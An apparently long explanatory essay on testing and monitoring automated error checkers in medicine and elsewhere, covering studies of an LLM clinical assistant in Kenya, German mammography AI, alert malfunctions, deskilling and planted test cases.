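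Clinicians did not fully comply with AI Consult's alerts 805 times, and at least 521 of those responses were unjustified, even assuming that as many unjustified responses as possible were cases of full compliance. Studies of medication alerts usually find the reverse, with reviewers often approving of most overrides. Much of AI Consult's potential benefit may therefore have been lost after the alert appeared.

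However, the 92% doesn't measure how often flagged decisions were wrong, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if the original decision was acceptable. The first study better shows how well the colors identified errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where AI Consult's last verdict on the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and still 34% where it was green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color, so those verdicts didn't help identify errors.

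Clinicians may also follow the wrong advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reviewed an earlier version that clinicians had to open themselves. It found that harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 58% of cases, while helpful advice reduced a risk in only 22%. In most of the cases with major safety concerns, the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Following such advice requires no change, whereas following helpful advice often does, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians prefer bad advice.

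The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

Even a correction that improves the treatment may not change the patient's outcome. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors in primary care evidently cause no harm that appears within two weeks, because many illnesses clear up anyway or the harm comes later.

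If every treatment failure resulted from an error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, in line with the first study, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%, or by 2.6 patients in 1,000. The trial's best estimate is a larger drop, about five in 1,000. This is a reason to suspect that the estimate is partly due to luck, unless the tool mainly catches the most dangerous errors.

A benefit of that size could still be worthwhile. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, so if it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost $8 in model fees, not counting staff time or development.

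### A safety net for mammograms

PRAIM, a study of breast screening in Germany, is closer to a pure veto test. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately, and if either finds it suspicious, a group decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

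The study's software had a "safety net" that activated only after a radiologist had called a scan normal. If the AI had classified the scan as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The next table shows the results for the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

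| | Number of women |
| --- | --- |
| AI considered the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and radiologists accepted 48% of them. Cancer was diagnosed after 9% of the alerts, so at least that share were correct. Among women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of those recalled under ordinary screening.

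The share of correct alerts that radiologists heeded is unknown, because nobody immediately tested the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected. If none of those 1,156 alerts was correct, radiologists heeded every correct one. If 10% were correct, radiologists missed about 116 cancers and heeded roughly 64% of correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers that appear in these women over the following two to three years.

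According to the study, the 204 cancers found through the safety net would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have noticed some of them. After adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of this increase.

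PRAIM was not randomized, so its results depend more on statistical adjustment than the Kenyan trial's do. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan. The software tagged more than half of all scans as "normal" in advance, and some radiologists used it for those but switched to another program for the rest. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis to give most weight to scans that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the software.

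As in Kenya, the adjustment reversed a result. Radiologists using the software recalled more women in the raw figures (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4) but slightly fewer after adjustment (37.4, against 38.3). PRAIM's result depends on whether the researchers adjusted for everything that mattered. Randomization would have avoided this problem because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. The researchers' additional checks support the result but cannot rule out an unmeasured difference.

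The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less careful. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 0.23 when they didn't. If the tags caused the whole difference, they led to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 cancers diagnosed after safety-net alerts. The difference may also be due to chance or to which scans radiologists chose to read with the software.

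More than half of the additional cancers were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm, so the number of cancers found is an incomplete measure of benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings after a normal result.

### Running silently first

Before showing anyone a checker's flags, an organization can run the software silently on live cases. Reviewers can then judge random samples of the decisions it would have flagged and those it would have let through, to estimate its sensitivity and positive predictive value on the organization's own cases.

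Problems often appear only when a checker runs silently, without affecting decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI this way at 12 British sites, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed from earlier data. At Penda, AI Consult at first raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. Clinicians reported the problem, but a reviewer reading silent alerts would have noticed it too.

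Silent running raises an ethical problem. In the first Kenyan study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. AI Consult had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden. Nobody can know whether showing them would have saved the patient. In the group where clinicians could see the alerts, an infant died despite red alerts recommending oxygen, which the clinician may not have noticed.

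Before the silent phase starts, the organization should decide whether someone will read the most serious silent alerts the same day. Same-day review would protect patients but make the comparison less clean, because the checker would affect some cases in the silent group. Alternatively, the organization can run the checker on past records first and keep the live silent phase short. Once reviewers have found that a type of alert is usually right and prevents serious harm, withholding those alerts is hard to justify.

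### Randomizing clinicians

Randomizing clinicians is less simple than randomizing individual patients, but it reduces the risk that clinicians will apply what they learn from the checker to patients they see without it. The organization should randomize clinicians separately within each clinic or ward so that differences between sites do not distort the comparison.

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient provides less new information. Researchers allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which they have to increase the sample:

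1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. The Kenyan trial used an assumed design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. With 900 patients per clinician, the design effect would be about 6. Ten times as many patients would provide only about 2.5 times as much information, so recruiting more clinicians helps much more than running the trial for longer.

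### Recording decisions before and after the flag

The software should save each decision before it displays any flag, then save the final version too. Reviewers can then judge a sample of both versions from each of the two groups, without knowing which group or version they are reading.

Comparing initial and final decisions within the checker group shows what the flags changed. Comparing initial decisions between the groups shows whether people decide differently because they expect a check, as tennis officials did under Hawk-Eye. The sample has to include decisions the checker didn't flag, since carelessness does the most harm there.

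None of the studies above compared the original decisions people made with and without a checker. Korom and colleagues had a comparison group, but their physicians rated only the final notes. Abaluck and colleagues rated the original plans, but every health worker knew that the model would comment, so the study cannot show whether they wrote worse plans because they expected its comments.

### Counting the harm from false alarms

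A test that counts only prevented errors will make almost any checker look good, so evaluators also have to count the correct decisions that people changed after the checker flagged them. In Nigeria, for example, a model's comments led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections.

A test should include a regular search for delayed treatment, as the Philadelphia warfarin trial did, because harm from delay is easy to miss. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed none of the 33 recorded serious adverse events to AI Consult. This is reassuring about obvious harm, but a reviewer may not recognize that a patient went without a drug because a clinician hesitated.

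The checker's effect on visit length also matters. In the first Kenyan study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13 minutes without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. If the longer visits were typical, a busy clinic would see fewer patients, and the results would not include those it turned away.

### How many patients a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of some event from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

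7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, multiplied by the design effect. The table applies this to several outcomes, with a design effect of 1.5 throughout.

| Outcome | Rate without the checker | Reduction to detect | Patients needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment error, judged from notes | 57% | 13% | about 2,100 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 50% | about 6,900 |
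| Treatment failure | 2% | 13% | about 128,000 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.35% | 20% | about 300,000 |

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a 50% reduction in treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that reduced treatment errors by 13%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. If each clinician saw 90 patients, that trial would need more than 1,500 clinicians, about 15 times as many as took part in the Kenyan one.

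For rare harms, a trial can instead aim to show that the checker is not worse than ordinary practice by more than a limit set in advance. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for interval cancers (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), although its AI was more an adviser than a checker because it sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group had an interval cancer within two years, against 93 of 52,872 in the other group. That difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, even in a trial of more than 100,000 women.

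Few organizations can run a trial of that size alone. A hospital can test on a few thousand patients whether a checker reduces errors, and pool its data on deaths and other serious harm with hospitals that use the same software. It should choose the outcomes and the largest acceptable increase in harm before it sees any results.

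## Keeping the checker and its users reliable after launch

A trial tests one version of a checker with one group of patients and staff. After launch, any of these can change, and the checker can stop working without anyone noticing.

### When silence means the checker is broken

A checker that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no errors. When a hospital's laboratory software fails, staff complain within minutes because results stop arriving, but when one of its medication alerts fails, doctors are just interrupted less often and may not notice.

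In July 2025, Wimbledon had just replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, which made the calls itself and so was an actor rather than a checker. *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reports that someone switched it off by mistake during a fourth-round match on Centre Court. No one noticed for three points, because the lack of a call normally means that the ball was in. On one of those points, a shot that clearly landed past the baseline went uncalled. Two other officials should have told the chair umpire that the system was down. The tournament then removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually. That prevents the same accident, but a status light in front of the umpire would also reveal failures with other causes.

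Hospital alerts have failed for much longer. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert about thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. Miliard reports in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* that the alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. ThinkReliability's *EHR Alert Failure* dates the failure from 2009 to February 2013, when staff noticed and fixed it.

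The same researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software. According to Miliard's summary, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had them every year. Only 29 people answered. They could report only malfunctions that someone had found, though, so the true figures may be higher.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same causes of malfunctions across different organizations and software, including new codes, software upgrades, moving rules from one system to another, and mistakes in the original design. A single setting can cause both false alarms and misses. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving how a drug enters the body. For example, a rule meant for tablets might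 also object to a skin cream that hardly reaches the bloodstream.

### How to notice a silent failure

The simplest method is to count each rule's flags. If a rule normally raises λ flags a week, and they arrive at random, the chance of seeing none for t weeks is

e^(−λt).

A working rule that averages one flag a week has a 5% chance of staying silent for any given three weeks. If a hospital with 1,500 rules treated silences that unlikely as a sign of failure, about 75 working rules would look broken at any time. Waiting until the chance is one in 10,000 avoids this, but it takes about nine times the average gap between flags, which is nine weeks for this rule and nine years for one that raises a flag once a year.

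Statistical software can also look for sudden changes in the number of flags. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which all six methods tested found known malfunctions in four clinical systems. Finding an unknown malfunction without raising many false alarms is harder.

To test a rare flag, a hospital can have the software enter an order every night that should trigger the rule for a fictitious patient, and alert a technician if no flag appears. The test order has to pass through the same systems as a real one. If the Boston hospital had used a stored order with amiodarone's old identifier, the test might have succeeded every night while the alert failed for real patients.

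### Whether people lose skill

When a checker fails, patients depend on the skill of the people it was checking. After months of working with it, those people may have become worse at finding errors, an effect researchers call deskilling. Deskilling differs from relying on the checker's silence because it would persist even when people know the checker is off.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI prompts the doctor by marking possible growths on the screen during the examination, rather than checking a finished decision. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the centers introduced AI,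 counting how many found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), although all 19 doctors were experienced. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and the drop remained after adjustment for other differences. But the doctors and periods were not randomized, so a general trend, the season or a different mix of patients could have contributed, according to the review. The study also covers only three months in each period, in one country.

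A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
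| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of colonoscopy experience by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

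The two studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore disappear once people work alone again. But a hospital whose checker fails for a day is in the Polish situation, because its doctors have had no time to readjust. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is closer to that situation and contradicts the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues report that unassisted detection in that study did not decline after AI arrived, but they warn that doctors may have improved for other reasons over its three years.

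Baseball adds a little evidence. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, analyzed over a million pitches from Korea's top league, which handed all ball and strike calls to a machine in 2024. Umpires had called pitches differently depending on the count of balls and strikes, and the machine ended this. But because these umpires no longer make the calls, there is almost no evidence of how much skill they have kept. American umpires, who still call every pitch, stayed about as consistent as Lee and colleagues had forecast. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, studied three million earlier calls and concluded that monitoring, training and feedback improve umpires' skill over time.

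People may lose less skill with a checker than with an adviser, because they keep making the decisions and learn about some of their mistakes. An education study supports this. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less and practiced less. It suggests that alerts which mark an important decision without giving the answer can avoid this. But people using a checker don't practice finding the errors it catches, and it gives them no feedback on the ones it misses.

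### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have a way to keep screeners searching for threats they almost never find. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as real bombs and guns are in luggage. ASIS's *Spotting IEDs Amid the iPods* (2007) describes a test in which the miss rate rose to 16% when only a tenth of the images contained a threat.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. When a screener spots a threat and presses a button, the software reveals whether it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners then see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the images must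 retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

The method is useful for measuring attention. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for aviation security research, cites a study in which screeners found 2% fewer of the fictional threats after ten minutes of heavy work, and their performance then declined faster. However, a reliable score for one screener requires many images, because a screener who finds 88% of fictional threats in the long run could easily score from 79% to 97% on 50 of them.

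It is less certain that planted images help screeners find real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues infer a benefit from research on rare targets and on feedback, but real weapons turn up too rarely for airports to measure it directly. Tests in which inspectors carry actual weapons through security could provide the missing evidence.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. For example, a weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe or lie where no attacker would hide it. Faults appeared in 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who look for such faults could score well and still miss a real weapon.

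### Planting errors without causing harm

The closest hospital equivalent to an airport screener is the pharmacist who approves orders after the checker has examined them. The hospital could add orders for fictitious patients to the pharmacist's queue, some with an error that the checker cannot detect. Whatever the pharmacist decides, the software deletes the order before anyone can prepare the drug, then tells the pharmacist it was a test. A bank could test the employee who approves payments in the same way, using a fictitious payment that has a wrong account number and is disconnected from the system that moves money.

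Even a few planted errors would make harmful orders much more common among those the pharmacist sees. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, the checker lets through 9,415, of which 10 are harmful, or about one in 940. Adding one harmful test order for every 100 real ones raises this to about one in 90. Pharmacists would have little extra to read, but those who expect more errors may also question more good orders, so the hospital has to count how often that happens too.

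Several precautions would limit the risks:

- The software never changes a real patient's record or a real payment.
- It stops the tests during emergencies and when the queue is long.
- Test orders copy the details of real ones closely enough that staff cannot recognize them by a strange name or an empty record.
- Managers use the results to find weaknesses in the system, and judge individuals only on large numbers of tests.

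The hospital cannot plant an error in a doctor's own decision, but the practice cases suggested earlier for false alerts could also include dangerous drugs that the checker lets through. Doctors will probably be more careful in a practice case than on a busy ward, so the results would probably overstate how often they catch such errors at work. Airport research does not show that either method would work in medicine, so a hospital should try either one on a small scale first.

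### When the world changes around the rules

A rule can start to malfunction even if nobody edits it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six months of hospital alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies. One alert warned when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, although technicians found no fault in its logic. It came to account for almost 10% of all overridden alerts.

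The alert began as a tool for infection-control staff but was later changed to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. At the site with the most overrides, nurses felt this kind of surveillance was not their job. The reviewers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them.

Changes in patients or guidelines can cause similar trouble. If a hospital opens a children's ward, a dosing rule written for adults may raise many false alarms there and miss real overdoses. When guidelines change, a rule may flag what is now the recommended treatment.

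A new version of an AI model can change thousands of verdicts at once. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on the same 10,000 past decisions. If they agree on 9,800, reviewers can concentrate on the other 200 to see which version was right. They should look at the errors that only the old version caught, because a new version can be better on average and still miss something dangerous that the old one found. Errors that both versions miss won't be among the 200, so reviewers also need to check a sample of the decisions on which the versions agree.

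### Who may add or remove a flag

A few alerts can cause much of the burden. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent alert reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time, often because a doctor had opened the record before the pharmacist had finished.

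An alert can be unsafe to delete even if users override it most of the time. Nurses overrode 98% of the alerts about suicidal patients, partly because a past diagnosis such as depression could trigger them even if the patient was in the hospital for something else. Changing the trigger could remove many false alarms while still protecting patients at risk. About half of the interruptions also concerned regulatory or other compliance requirements, so the clinic may not have been allowed to drop them.

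Evidence that removing alerts helps is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* concludes that several ways of reducing the alert burden are feasible, but only single-site studies have shown this. Al Wahsh and colleagues do not report how staff or patients fared after changes to the alerts, and call for research on this. A hospital could produce better evidence by turning off an alert on a random half of its wards. If the alert was causing fatigue, staff on those wards should heed more of the remaining correct flags than staff on the other wards.

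Al Wahsh and colleagues also recommend that each alert have an owner in the clinical department that uses it. The owner could approve changes together with a pharmacist and a technician. Anyone should be able to propose a new flag, but it should first run silently, as a new checker would. An annual review date would prevent forgotten alerts from piling up. If the owner misses the date, the software should remind someone more senior and leave the alert on, so that it doesn't expire without anyone noticing.

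Someone on duty also needs the power to turn off a rule that suddenly blocks urgent treatment. The software should tell everyone who relies on the rule that it is off, and keep reminding the rule's owner until it is working again.

### What to monitor

The normal values in the next table come from the earlier break-even example. The triggers are suggestions for that example, and each organization has to set its own.

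| Measure | Normal value | Trigger for an investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags per 1,000 decisions, in total and for each rule | 67 in total | The rate doubles or halves, or a test order raises no flag |
| Share of flags that are correct, from 200 reviewed each month | 27% | Below 20% |
| Heeding rate, over three months | 50% | Below 40% |
| Initial error rate, before any flag appears | 2% | Above 2.5% |
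| Errors people catch in practice cases or on planned days without the checker | The result before launch | A fall of one-fifth |

The first trigger follows Al Wahsh and colleagues, who looked for alerts whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. Counts for rare rules fluctuate too much for this comparison, so the test order is more useful for them. The trigger for the heeding rate is set somewhat above the rate of about 27% below which this checker does more harm than good.

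The initial error rate takes the most work to measure. Reviewers have to judge about 2,400 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.75%, the break-even point in this example. A hospital that cannot do this every three months could do it once a year and after every major upgrade.

The last two measures help distinguish carelessness from lost skill. On days without the checker, people know that nobody will catch their mistakes. If they do as well on those days as they did before launch, but make more initial errors when the checker is running, they still have the skill and are leaving the checking to the software. Planted errors and a clearer division of checks may then help. If they also do worse than before launch on days without the checker, they need practice, and the hospital needs extra staff to check orders whenever the software is down.
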